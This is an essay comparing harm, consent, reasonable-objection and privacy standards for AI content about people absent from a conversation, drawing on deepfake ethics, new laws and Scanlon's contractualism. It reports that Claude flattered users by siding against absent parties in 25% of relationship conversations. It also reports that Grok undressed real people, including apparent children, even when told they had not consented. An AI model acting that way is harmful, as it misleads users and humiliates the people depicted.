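# Reasonable objection, expectation of privacy and hypothetical consent as standards for AI content about absent people

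## Absent people and why a standard is needed

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with someone who is not in the conversation. For example, a well-meaning user who is afraid of saying the wrong thing pastes in a friend's messages about her divorce and asks how to reply. The assistant interprets the friend's state of mind and drafts a reply, using her words, her husband's name and perhaps the terms of the settlement. The friend and her husband are both absent people, meaning people whom the content describes, depicts or concerns but who take no part in the conversation with the AI.

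Requests like this are common. *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026) describes people who paste texts from partners, friends and parents into a chatbot to find out what the sender meant, or whether the sender is a narcissist. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some idea of scale. The company, which makes Claude, sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and classified about 6% of them, roughly 38,000, as requests for personal guidance. Relationships made up 12% of those requests.

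The friend has a stake in how the assistant characterises her. Anthropic measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and found it in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. An automated classifier made these judgements. The percentages will become outdated, since in Anthropic's tests the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance, but a better model still has only the user's account.

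The divorcing friend also has a stake in the reply. Bustle's *Is ChatGPT Ruining Your Friendships?* describes a woman whose best friend of more than two decades texted her condolences on the anniversary of her grandmother's death. The wording and the em dashes convinced the woman that an AI had written the message. She thanked her friend politely and, a week or so later, took the message as a sign to let the friendship go. She may have been wrong about who wrote it, but the friendship still suffered. AI help can also benefit relationships. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of AI help with personal communication, about half the interviewees saw little or no effect on their relationships, while others found that it helped them manage conflicts and understand the other person's point of view. The divorcing friend might get a kinder reply because the user asked an AI for help.

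The absent person has no say in the exchange. She cannot correct the user's account or ask the user to leave out the part about the children, and she will probably never learn that the exchange took place. Whether the assistant helps, helps in part or declines, it makes a decision that concerns her, and a standard is a rule for making that decision in her absence.

### How absent people enter a conversation

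*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but come to involve other people. The assistants are built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The review distinguishes two indirect kinds of involvement. In information-mediated involvement, the other person appears in the user's own messages, emails, documents or images. In sensing-mediated involvement, a microphone or camera picks up whoever is nearby, as when a note-taking program captures everyone in a meeting.

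Finer distinctions help with questions about content. A user may *describe* the absent person in the user's own words or *quote* her, as with the divorce messages. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle other people's information, mentions a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing third parties' details to get help drafting an article. A user may ask the assistant to *depict* someone, in a picture or as a character in a story, or to *imitate* her, for instance by answering as she would so the user can rehearse a difficult talk. A device may *record* her. The assistant may also *infer* things about her that nobody told it. Chen and colleagues write much more about recording and inference than about depiction or imitation.

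Inference differs from the other cases because nobody needs to have disclosed the fact itself. Chen and colleagues report that agents with access to a user's archives can combine scattered details from messages, emails, calendars and documents into sensitive conclusions about people the user knows. For example, a friend may never have written that she is drinking again, but twenty messages sent at three in the morning may be enough for an assistant to suggest it, rightly or wrongly.

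There is little research on the friend's situation. The reviewers coded 123 cases in which an additional person was involved. In 100 of them the involvement was direct, meaning that the person used the assistant, shared it or communicated with its user through it. Of the 23 indirect cases, 15 involved sensing and only 8 involved information in the user's material. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and the reviewers warn against reading them as rates of real-world harm. The tools that researchers have built and tested to give affected people some control also deal with sensing. They crop camera frames or filter out bystanders' voices, which would not help a friend whose words the user pastes into the assistant.

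### Interdependent privacy

Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for situations where one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. The idea predates ChatGPT. *"If You Can't Beat them, Join them"* (2017) traces it to work on social apps, where a game-theoretic model with two players and one app showed how one person's choice affects the other's privacy. Economic modelling from the same literature found that even rational users who care about their friends' well-being may adopt apps that invade those friends' privacy. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) lists location data, genome data and social networks as areas where the problem arises.

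The best-known case is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The firm collected Facebook data from people who had agreed to take a survey, and also from their friends, who had not agreed. Hussain and colleagues pass on a distinction between two sources of such exposure. Some data involve several people at once, such as a group photo, a shared calendar entry or the divorce messages. Other data concern one person but correlate with facts about others, because friends tend to resemble each other and relatives share genes. For example, a user who uploads her own genetic test gives the assistant information about her brother, even if she doesn't mention him.

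People tend to disclose information about others to AI assistants as a by-product of asking for help. Real ChatGPT logs in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) show that users commonly shared other people's personal data when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. The logs came from people who had chosen to share their conversations, so they may not represent users in general. Users also revealed more details over the course of a conversation as they responded to the chatbot's advice. Some users were careful, including one who replaced every name with a placeholder when asking for help analysing patients' messages.

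That user had taken the three steps in Kamleitner and Mitchell's framework, which Hussain and colleagues summarise: realising that data are flowing, recognising that someone else has a stake in them, and respecting that stake. Any standard for AI content makes the assistant partly responsible for these steps, and it can take the last two when the user has not.

### Four acts

A standard may treat the same information differently depending on whether someone stores it, uses it to create new content, or passes it on. In an example from outside AI, Elliott (2026) recounts in *When private chats go public* that she texted a joke to a close friend, who sent back a screenshot and said the joke belonged in her book. The friend then admitted that she had been saving their exchanges for years as material for a novel, with Elliott as a character. Saving the messages is storage, turning Elliott into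 a character creates new content about her, and publishing the novel would pass that content on. Elliott was unsettled before anyone had published anything, though she concedes that she was now using the episode for an article of her own.

The remaining act, discussing a person privately with the AI, looks like the mildest. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) studied people who talk to AI companions and found that participants felt in some respects safer confiding in the program than in people they knew. Gossip with an AI does not get back to colleagues, but it does reach a company, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) points out that commercial systems feed what users disclose into back-end data pipelines. A standard needs to specify whether private discussion with an AI already counts as passing the matter to a third party.

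A plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026 makes that harder. It lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's old texts, summarise group chats and draft replies. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, notes that the user must approve the access but nobody else in those threads has to. Paul Walsh, a security specialist Sataua interviewed, distinguishes taking a screenshot, which breaks one person's trust, from letting a third party inside the conversation. OpenAI replies that the plugin runs locally by default, builds no index and reads messages only when a request calls for them. Another specialist, Dave Richardson, thought Walsh went a little too far in comparing the plugin with spyware, but still saw significant risk. With the plugin, the user no longer has to select which of the divorcing friend's messages the assistant sees.

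Information can also be stored without anyone intending it. Many assistants keep a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that shapes later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's memory and found that the system determines what is stored more than the user does. About 28% of entries contained personal data as defined by European data-protection law, and 54% of participants had entries in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. These figures describe users' memories in general, not facts about absent people specifically. But a note that the user's friend is getting divorced would be stored in the same memory and could resurface months later in an unrelated conversation.

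According to Hussain and colleagues, the privacy researchers Liu and Biczók distinguish improper sharing, improper storage and improper processing, meaning analysis that leaks something about others. Their scheme has no obvious place for creating content about someone. A comic poem about the friend's marriage might reveal only what her whole circle already knows, and she could still mind that it exists.

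### Five standards

The possible standards range between two simple extremes. Under the *harm standard*, an assistant may produce content about an absent person unless it damages or is likely to damage her interests. Under the *actual-consent standard*, it may do so only if she has actually agreed.

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), a commentary on draft EU rules, gives an example that shows the difference between a consent standard and a harm standard. Alice and Bob have both agreed that their email provider may analyse their messages. Alice writes to Bob about Carol, and the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who has not agreed to the analysis. According to the commentary, the analysis invades Carol's privacy because she did not consent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, proposed a rule that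 analysis based on users' consent must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of the other people whose data the messages contain. Taken alone, that wording would not oblige anyone to ask Carol. It is closer to the harm standard, although a person's rights can be adversely affected without any other harm.

Three further standards lie between these two. Under the *reasonable-objection standard*, an assistant may produce the content unless the absent person would object and her objection would be reasonable. The *expectation-of-privacy test* comes from law, where a court decides whether someone in the person's position could reasonably expect the matter to stay private. Applied to AI content, it would require an assistant to withhold the content if she could. Under a standard of *hypothetical consent*, an assistant may produce the content if the person never consented but would have done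 so under stated conditions, such as being asked and informed.

### Predictive and normative readings

All three middle standards can be read in two ways, which can give different results. On a *predictive reading*, a standard depends on what the person, or most people, would in fact say. On a *normative reading*, it depends on what the person would be justified in saying. Suppose the divorcing friend dislikes AI and would be angry to learn that anyone had put her messages through a chatbot, even for a kind purpose. She would say no, but on the normative reading someone still has to judge whether disliking AI is a good enough reason to limit how her friend gets advice. Now suppose she is so easy-going that she would agree to anything, including a comic poem about her marriage for an office party. The predictive answer would be yes, but on the normative reading she might still have good grounds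 for a complaint that she would never make.

The predictive reading can also be about either people in general or this particular woman. If most people would not mind a friend asking a chatbot how to comfort them, the general prediction is that people would consent, even though the prediction for this woman is that she would refuse.

The reasonable-objection standard combines a prediction that the absent person would object with a judgement that the objection is reasonable. An expectation of privacy can mean what people do expect or what they are entitled to expect. Hypothetical consent can mean the answer the absent person would have given if asked, or the answer they would have had good reason to give. The distinction between prediction and judgement affects what counts as evidence. A survey or the absent person's past remarks can show that a prediction is wrong. Such evidence may also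 bear on whether an objection is justified, but it cannot show that the objection is unjustified.

In everyday life people seldom distinguish between whether someone would be hurt and whether the hurt would be justified. One participant in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* had a rule of telling the AI nothing about anyone that would be upsetting to say to that person's face. In La Nación's *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?*, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB offers a similar test, that people should not use AI to write their wedding vows if they would be uncomfortable telling their partner. Both rules rely on the user's own discomfort, which could come from expecting the other person to be hurt or from suspecting that the hurt would be justified.

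## The two outer standards: harm alone and actual consent

People usually talk about each other without asking permission. A woman who tells her sister about a row with her husband does not ask him first, and hardly anyone thinks she should. Defenders of the harm standard want the same freedom for people who talk to an AI. Defenders of actual consent point to cases, mostly sexual ones, where using someone without asking wrongs her even if no harm follows.

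### The case for harm alone

The harm standard comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may restrict what people do against their will only to prevent harm to others. Offence was not enough, and he complained of people who treat any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves. One of his examples concerns speech about absent people. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The dealer has agreed to neither, but the shouting could lead the mob to attack him.

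A consent rule would also give wrongdoers a veto. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to help her write a complaint about a manager who keeps touching her. Under the actual-consent standard, the assistant would need the manager's agreement before describing what he did, and he would refuse. The people with the most to hide would refuse most often. A reporter investigating a mayor and a comedian who wants to mock him would face the same obstacle. Reporters do not ask their subjects for permission to publish, though they often ask them for comment.

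Under a strict consent rule, anyone who appears in a story can veto it. A childhood memoir may include parents, siblings, teachers and neighbours, and any of them could stop it. Some will be dead or impossible to trace. Asking for consent can also cause the problem the user wants to avoid. The user who wants help replying to her divorcing friend is afraid of saying the wrong thing, and to get consent she would have to tell her friend that she wants to show the messages to a chatbot.

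The harm standard also has trouble with the employee's complaint. An accurate complaint may lose the manager his job, which damages his interests, so the standard, read literally, would stop the assistant from helping. Mill held that only harm to others can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination gains at the losers' expense, and society rightly allows it. The harm standard needs a similar exception for justified damage, and someone then has to judge which damage is justified.

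Mill's argument also needs adapting before it applies to AI. He was writing about coercion by the state and public opinion, but an assistant that declines to help coerces nobody. The employee can still write the complaint herself. The argument becomes stronger as people come to rely on assistants for writing, particularly people who would struggle to write a formal complaint alone.

Writers and critics of memoir faced these questions long before AI developers did. In *Vulnerable Subjects* (2004), the literary scholar G. Thomas Couser examined memoir, biography and other nonfiction whose subjects are close to the author and poorly placed to object or give meaningful consent. One of his cases is *The Broken Cord*, Michael Dorris's book about raising an adopted son with fetal alcohol syndrome. The book brought the condition to wide public notice, but it also exposed a young man whose disability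 made it hard for him to judge what that would mean. Couser drew on principles from medical ethics, including respect for autonomy and the duty to avoid harm, and argued that the ethical stakes rise with the closeness of the relationship and the subject's dependence on the writer.

His work raises problems for both the consent standard and the harm standard. Consent offers little protection to people who cannot validly give it, and a rule that forbade all writing about them would keep their lives out of literature. A portrait can also fail to respect someone's autonomy without doing her any damage that would count under a harm standard.

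### The case for actual consent

Philosophers use the term bare wronging for an act that wrongs someone without harming her. Someone who promises not to photograph a friend and then secretly does so has wronged the friend, even if nobody ever sees the picture. A trespasser who walks through an empty house and disturbs nothing has wronged the owner. Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that some AI content about real people belongs in this category.

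His main example comes from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A posts pictures and videos of herself online. B feeds them into a deep-learning program and makes a pornographic deepfake, a synthetic video of A doing things she never did. In the example, A can never find out and nobody else can ever see the video. Öhman expects most people to think that B still does something wrong. Yet most people also accept private sexual fantasies, and under these conditions the video looks much like a fantasy with technical help. Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma. Anyone who condemns the video and accepts the fantasy has to find a difference between them.

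A suffers none of the usual harms, such as distress, job loss or blackmail. Kirkpatrick accepts that treating someone as a sexual object often wrongs her, but he does not see how being objectified makes A's life any worse when B never meets her or mentions her to anyone.

Öhman answers that deepfake pornography is part of a wider system that degrades women, even if no single video contributes much to it. A defender of the harm standard could accept this, since the harm falls on women as a group. Kirkpatrick replies that B would also wrong a rich, straight, white man by making such a video of him. If that is right, the oppression of women explains why the practice is worse for them, but it does not explain each victim's individual complaint.

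Another answer appeals to a right over one's own image. De Ruiter argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) that image and voice are so closely tied to identity that people have a moral right to protection against hyper-realistic manipulation of them. She thinks the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed, and she does not think all deepfakes are wrong. Because this condition depends on what the person would object to, not on whether anyone asked her, it is closer to the reasonable-objection standard than to actual consent. Kirkpatrick thinks de Ruiter explains only why it is wrong to spread a deepfake, because a video that nobody else sees cannot change the depicted person's social identity. Story and Jenkins similarly find it far from obvious that making deepfake pornography and keeping it private is inherently wrong.

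Kirkpatrick's own explanation is that people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice, separate from any interest in the results. He compares the deepfake to a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay, but B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature and pays himself exactly £50. B gets only the money he was owed, but he wrongs A by making a decision that belonged to A. Kirkpatrick then imagines a deepfake that reproduces, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed and released. The deepfake reveals nothing new about the actor, but the actor agreed only to the original film. If the actor had also agreed to the deepfake, it would not wrong them, even if it later caused harm.

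In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn also looks for the objection that people whose images were used can make on their own behalf, rather than one made on behalf of women or society. She concludes that using someone's likeness in pornography requires that person's permission.

A defender of the harm standard can reply that Öhman's example misleads people. In real life B cannot guarantee that the video will stay secret, since thieves steal phones, hackers break into accounts and couples fall out. People may condemn B because they are used to such risks and cannot set them aside, even when the example rules them out. If so, real private deepfakes fail the harm standard because they may leak, and the perfectly secret one is harmless and permissible. A similar reply applies to the forged cheque, because a bank that tolerated harmless forgeries would soon face harmful ones.

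The defender could instead count the loss of control over one's image as a harm. Mill tied harm to interests that ought to count as rights, and control over sexual images of oneself is a good candidate. But then every sexual use of someone's image without permission is harmful by definition, and the harm standard gives the same answers as the consent standard for sexual content.

The argument for consent therefore depends on people agreeing that B acts wrongly, and doesn't require a hidden harm. Kirkpatrick concedes that some people disagree. He calls this an intuition stalemate and offers his account to those who already think B acts wrongly.

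Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to a narrow range of content. Kirkpatrick lists four uses of a person's image that need no consent: showing a stranger's photograph to a hairdresser, painting a celebrity in oils from a public photograph, drawing a crude cartoon of a politician, and fantasising over a yearbook picture. He distinguishes depiction, where an artist interprets the subject through their own skill, from simulation, where a program uses the subject's biometric data to generate a new performance. Fantasising over the yearbook picture is neither, because the fantasy stays in the viewer's head.

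This distinction gives some odd results. A photorealistic nude of a colleague, drawn by hand and kept in a drawer, counts as depiction, although the colleague might object to it for the same reasons as to a deepfake. An AI-generated cartoon of a politician might count as simulation, although it serves the same purpose as the animator's. The divorcing friend's messages contain no biometric data, so an assistant that summarises them describes her without simulating her. If the assistant speaks in her cloned voice so that the user can rehearse a conversation, it comes much closer to Kirkpatrick's concern.

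A consent rule also requires someone who can be asked. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) discuss "frankenporn", which fuses parts of different women into one pliable character. The character cannot consent to anything, and the women may be unrecognisable, even to themselves.

### Where the law requires consent

Lawmakers have required actual consent mainly for sexual images. They differ on whether a prosecutor must also show harm and whether the law covers unshared images.

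The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, which the Act calls digital forgeries. It defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud or coercion. A guess that the person would not have minded does not meet that definition. For forgeries of adults, however, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the offence does not cover matters of public concern. The criminal provisions therefore combine the two outer standards. The removal provisions are closer to consent alone. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request stating that the person in it did not consent to its publication. Neither set of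 provisions covers someone who makes a forgery of an adult and keeps it.

The law in England and Wales does cover that person. Under the amended Sexual Offences Act 2003, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is an offence unless the sharer reasonably believes that they consent. An offence in force since February 2026 applies the same test to creating a fake intimate image of an adult. Neither offence requires harm or intent to cause distress, so B would be committing a crime in England even if his video could never leak. He would be protected if he reasonably but mistakenly believed that A had agreed, but not if he reasonably believed only that she would have agreed if asked.

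The EU has concentrated on the tools by amending the AI Act, its general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, since 2 December 2026 nobody may place on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that generates non-consensual sexually explicit or intimate content. Fines run up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

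Summaries of the ban word the consent requirement differently. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, on the political agreement reached in May, refers to systems that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, "without that person's consent". The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) says "explicit consent". The stricter wording would prevent a developer from inferring agreement from silence or a past relationship.

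The ban may not apply to B personally. An AI Act text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published in January exempts individuals from the duties of AI users when they act in a "purely personal non-professional activity". If the exemption survived the amendments adopted in July, the ban binds the company that supplied B's software but not B. Euronews (2026) reported that the May agreement requires developers of large models to build permanent blocks into their core software. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

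Denmark's government proposed a consent rule in 2025 that went beyond sexual images. Its bill to amend copyright law required a person's consent before anyone publicly shared a realistic digital imitation of her face, voice or other personal features. The bill made exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. Without them, a politician could have blocked any realistic parody of herself. Like the American Act, the bill did not restrict imitations that were kept private.

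### Grok

Image editing by Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, tested these rules before all of them were in force. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress the person or put them in a sexual pose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports an analysis by the research group AI Forensics of material posted between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of it showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, though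 another AI model made that estimate.

Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

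Official conclusions have taken much longer. In October 2026 Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content, but it had not issued even a provisional view. It had confirmed only a separate problem, that accounts without an age check could still reach some pornography on X, and X has since changed its systems. In early December Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as unfinished. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

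Both the harm standard and the actual consent standard would have ruled out generating an undressed image of a stranger on a public network, because it humiliates her and she never agreed to it. Grok's safeguards failed to apply even the simplest version of the consent standard. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports Reuters' finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images when users told it outright that the people in them had not consented.

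Private images caused a legal problem here too. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the UK's Online Safety Act treats AI images that users share like any other post, but doesn't cover some chatbots that interact only with their own user. Ofcom could therefore investigate images on X but not the creation of images in the separate Grok app. The new offence of creating such images applies to the person who requests them, so it does not close the gap in Ofcom's power over the service.

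After Ofcom approached Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, the company blocked users from generating images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. This goes further than a consent rule would, because it presumably also stops a swimwear model from generating a new picture of herself. An assistant usually can't check whether the person in a photograph has agreed, so it can either take the user's word, which protects nobody from a dishonest user, or refuse the whole category.

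### Ordinary requests

Refusing to make any sexual images of real people leaves an assistant only a little less useful, but needing consent from everyone it discussed would make it far less useful. It could not help a user comfort a friend who is getting divorced, help an employee complain about her manager, or summarise an email that mentions a colleague. Lawmakers avoid this problem by limiting their consent rules to intimate images or realistic imitations, so most requests about absent people fall under some other standard.

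The harm standard would allow too many of those requests. Suppose the user pastes in her friend's messages again, this time out of curiosity, and asks the assistant to guess why the couple stopped sleeping together. Then she asks for a comic poem about it and deletes the conversation. The friend never finds out and nothing bad happens to her, so the harm standard permits both requests. Yet the friend still seems to have a complaint about them that she would not have about the request for advice, although she consented to none of the three.

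## Would the person reasonably object?

The reasonable-objection standard can explain why the comic poem seems to wrong the divorcing friend while the request for advice does not. To apply it, an assistant has to predict whether she would object and judge whether her objection would be reasonable.

### Prediction and judgement

The prediction and the judgement often agree. The friend would probably be hurt to learn of the poem, and with good reason, because she described her marriage to get support, not to supply jokes. The standard therefore rules out the poem. When a user wants birthday present ideas for a brother who likes cycling, the brother would not object and would have no good reason to, so the assistant can help.

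Predicting that someone would object does not establish that the objection is reasonable. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to turn her diary into a dated account of her husband's violence for her lawyer. He would predictably be furious, but his wish to keep the violence secret does not entitle him to her silence, so the assistant may help under this standard. He could reasonably object only if she asked it to add something unfair, such as attacks that never happened.

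A very deferential person causes the opposite problem. Suppose an elderly father depends on his son for care and hates being a nuisance. The son wants a funny speech about his father's incontinence for a family party. If the son asked, the father would say he didn't mind, even though he has excellent grounds for objecting. The standard blocks content only when the person would object, so it allows the speech.

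That result is a reason to prefer a purely normative version, in which the assistant doesn't predict the father's reaction and considers only whether someone in his position would have good grounds to object. This protects the father, but it also overrules people who don't mind, such as a comedian who has joked on stage about her divorce for years and would love a poem about it. One fix is to count a person's willingness only when it does not come from fear or dependence. The assistant would then need to know why the father is so agreeable, which the son is unlikely to mention.

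### Scanlon's reasonable rejection

Either version needs an account of what makes an objection reasonable. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known one in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives his fuller wording, in which the principles must serve as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". In this theory, people object to principles rather than single acts, so the friend's complaint has to be about a general rule that lets people turn their friends' confidences into jokes.

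Under Scanlon's test, the friend can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her more than some alternative would burden anyone, but not if every alternative would burden someone else more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a reasonable person withdraws her objection when she sees that someone else's is more pressing. Scanlon compares everyone's reasons because he thinks morality consists in being able to justify one's conduct to each person. The abusive husband could not justify to his wife a principle that silenced her, because she would lose her legal protection under it and he would lose only his secrecy without it.

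Suikkanen's *Contractualism* retells an example from Scanlon. Equipment in a television transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for fifteen minutes, and millions are watching. Scanlon compares Jones's objection with each viewer's separately and doesn't add the viewers' losses together, however many viewers there are. Jones's objection is far stronger than any single viewer's, so the broadcast has to stop.

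This restriction matters for an assistant with millions of users. Under Scanlon's test, a developer can't add up many people's slight amusement at fake pictures of a stranger and weigh the total against her humiliation. Parfit (2017) thinks Scanlon is wrong to ignore numbers. Suppose doctors can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favours the one. But each of the thousand has years of life at stake, so the example gives little support for letting many people's slight amusement outweigh one woman's humiliation.

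Scanlon also limits which reasons count. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, explains that people must appeal to "generic" reasons, which come from common knowledge of what people have reason to want rather than from one person's aims and preferences. Examples include avoiding bodily injury, being able to rely on assurances, and being able to give special attention to friends and family. Anyone who confides in a friend has a generic reason to want the friend to keep the confidence. The divorcing friend would have this reason even if she were so easy-going that she would laugh at the poem, and loathing AI would not by itself strengthen her objection. Scanlon did not rely on actual agreement partly because he worried that self-sacrificing people, like the deferential father, would accept principles that are very bad for them.

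A burden does not have to make anyone's life worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. Someone can reject the racial principle because it fails to respect her as a person, even if her share of the burdens is identical. The friend can similarly object to a poem she will never read, because a principle allowing it would treat her trust as material for other people's entertainment. She can object on this ground even if the poem is acceptable under the harm standard.

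### One request, step by step

If the user's friend detested AI, she would object to the user's original request for help replying to her, but deciding whether her objection is reasonable takes more thought.

One principle that would permit the request is that people may show an assistant any private message they receive in order to get help answering it. Under this principle, people who confide in friends would lose some control over their words, and a company would receive details meant for one person. The friend's husband would also lose some privacy, though he wrote none of the messages. But the principle would help users who struggle to find the right words and who might otherwise say something hurtful or nothing at all.

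The next step is to look for alternatives. Requiring the sender's agreement would protect people who confide, but users would have to give up the help or ask a distressed friend for permission. A narrower principle would let the assistant help while using only the details that the reply needs. It would keep the settlement and the children out of the draft and the assistant's memory. The user loses almost nothing under this principle, and it removes much of what the friend has reason to fear. She can therefore reasonably reject the unrestricted principle but probably not the narrower one, so the assistant should follow the narrower one.

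The same comparison counts against writing the comic poem. If the assistant declines, the user loses a joke, and she can joke about something else. The friend's objection to having her confidence mocked is stronger than the user's objection to losing the joke.

The chance of a leak makes the comparison harder. Leaks may be rare, but over millions of conversations some people's messages will probably become public. Contractualists disagree about how to count such risks. Those who take the *ex-post* view consider what happened to people, so if a woman's messages leaked, her complaint counts in full and easily outweighs anyone's wish for help with a text. Those who take the *ex-ante* view consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount a burden by how unlikely it is.

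Both views give bad results in some cases. Suikkanen imagines a health policy that forces a few random people into dangerous medical experiments for everyone else's benefit. Each person has a 0.999 chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.001 chance of a loss of 1,000, so the policy's expected value for each is 99.9 − 1 = 98.9. The ex-ante view seems to permit this policy. The problem case for the ex-post view is a choice between two vaccines for a million children facing a deadly virus. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The ex-post view supports the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has the strongest complaint.

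Help with messages looks more like the vaccines than the experiments, since nobody exposes an unlucky few to harm to benefit the rest. That favours the ex-ante view and a permissive rule. But the comparison is weaker for people who never use an assistant. They share the risk when their friends use one and get little in return, except perhaps kinder replies.

Critics object that anyone who follows these steps ends up with the moral opinions they started with. To conclude that mocking a confidence is worse than losing a joke, a person already needs a view of how bad it is to betray a friend. Suikkanen counts seventeen philosophers who made objections of this kind after Scanlon's book appeared. He replies that the procedure still contributes something, because it excludes reasons that are not anyone's own, such as the general good. It also makes people identify the damage that words like "cruel"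 describe. Scanlon leaves the final weighing to judgement and offers no formula for it, so two assistants could follow every step above and still disagree about the poem.

### "Highly offensive to a reasonable person"

Courts have used a similar test. Section 652D of the second Restatement of Torts (1977), an influential summary of American law, refers to disclosing matter that "would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Australia's Chief Justice Gleeson used similar words in *ABC v Lenah Game Meats* (2001). According to *A Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, a chapter of proposals by the Australian Law Reform Commission, Gleeson thought some information, such as facts about health, relationships or money, is easy to recognise as private. He offered the "highly offensive" test for less obvious cases.

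In the House of Lords case *Campbell v. MGN Limited* (2004), the British judge Lord Nicholls gave two reasons for using the "highly offensive" test with care. The *Mirror* had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous and printed photographs taken secretly outside a meeting. Nicholls thought "highly offensive" suggested a stricter test than the one he preferred, which was whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. He also warned that the phrase could lead courts to confuse whether information is private with whether publishing it is justified. He thought the degree of intrusion and the public interest in a story should be considered only when deciding whether publication is justified.

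His point about strictness applies to AI content too. The friend might reasonably object if an assistant put her children's names in a draft that did not need them, though few people would call that highly offensive. A standard that required content to be highly offensive would exclude most everyday complaints.

Scanlon's test deliberately combines the two questions, so the confusion that worried Nicholls is harder to avoid. Whether the friend's objection is reasonable depends partly on what the user would lose. An assistant might decide that the manager who keeps touching an employee has no reasonable objection to her complaint, and then mention his depression, which she happens to know about, as though he had lost all claim to privacy. It would do better to ask how strong his claim is and then what the complaint requires, which is an account of the touching but not his medical history.

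### Who is the reasonable person?

Some legal scholars equate the reasonable person with the average person. Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court made fun of this approach by describing the average person as "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree". Other scholars say that reasonableness concerns how people ought to behave, because average people often behave badly.

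Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether ordinary judgements of what is reasonable match the average, the ideal or something in between. In his first experiment, 48 people recruited online gave a reasonable figure for each of 20 quantities, such as calories eaten in a day or books read in a year. Tobia compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals given by participants in an earlier study. The reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. When another 59 people answered as though they were on a jury, 18 of the 20 fell in between.

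In a third experiment, 217 people in separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable figure for thirteen quantities from legal disputes. For eleven of the thirteen, the reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal, with or without the word "legally". For instance, participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the legally reasonable delay at 10.

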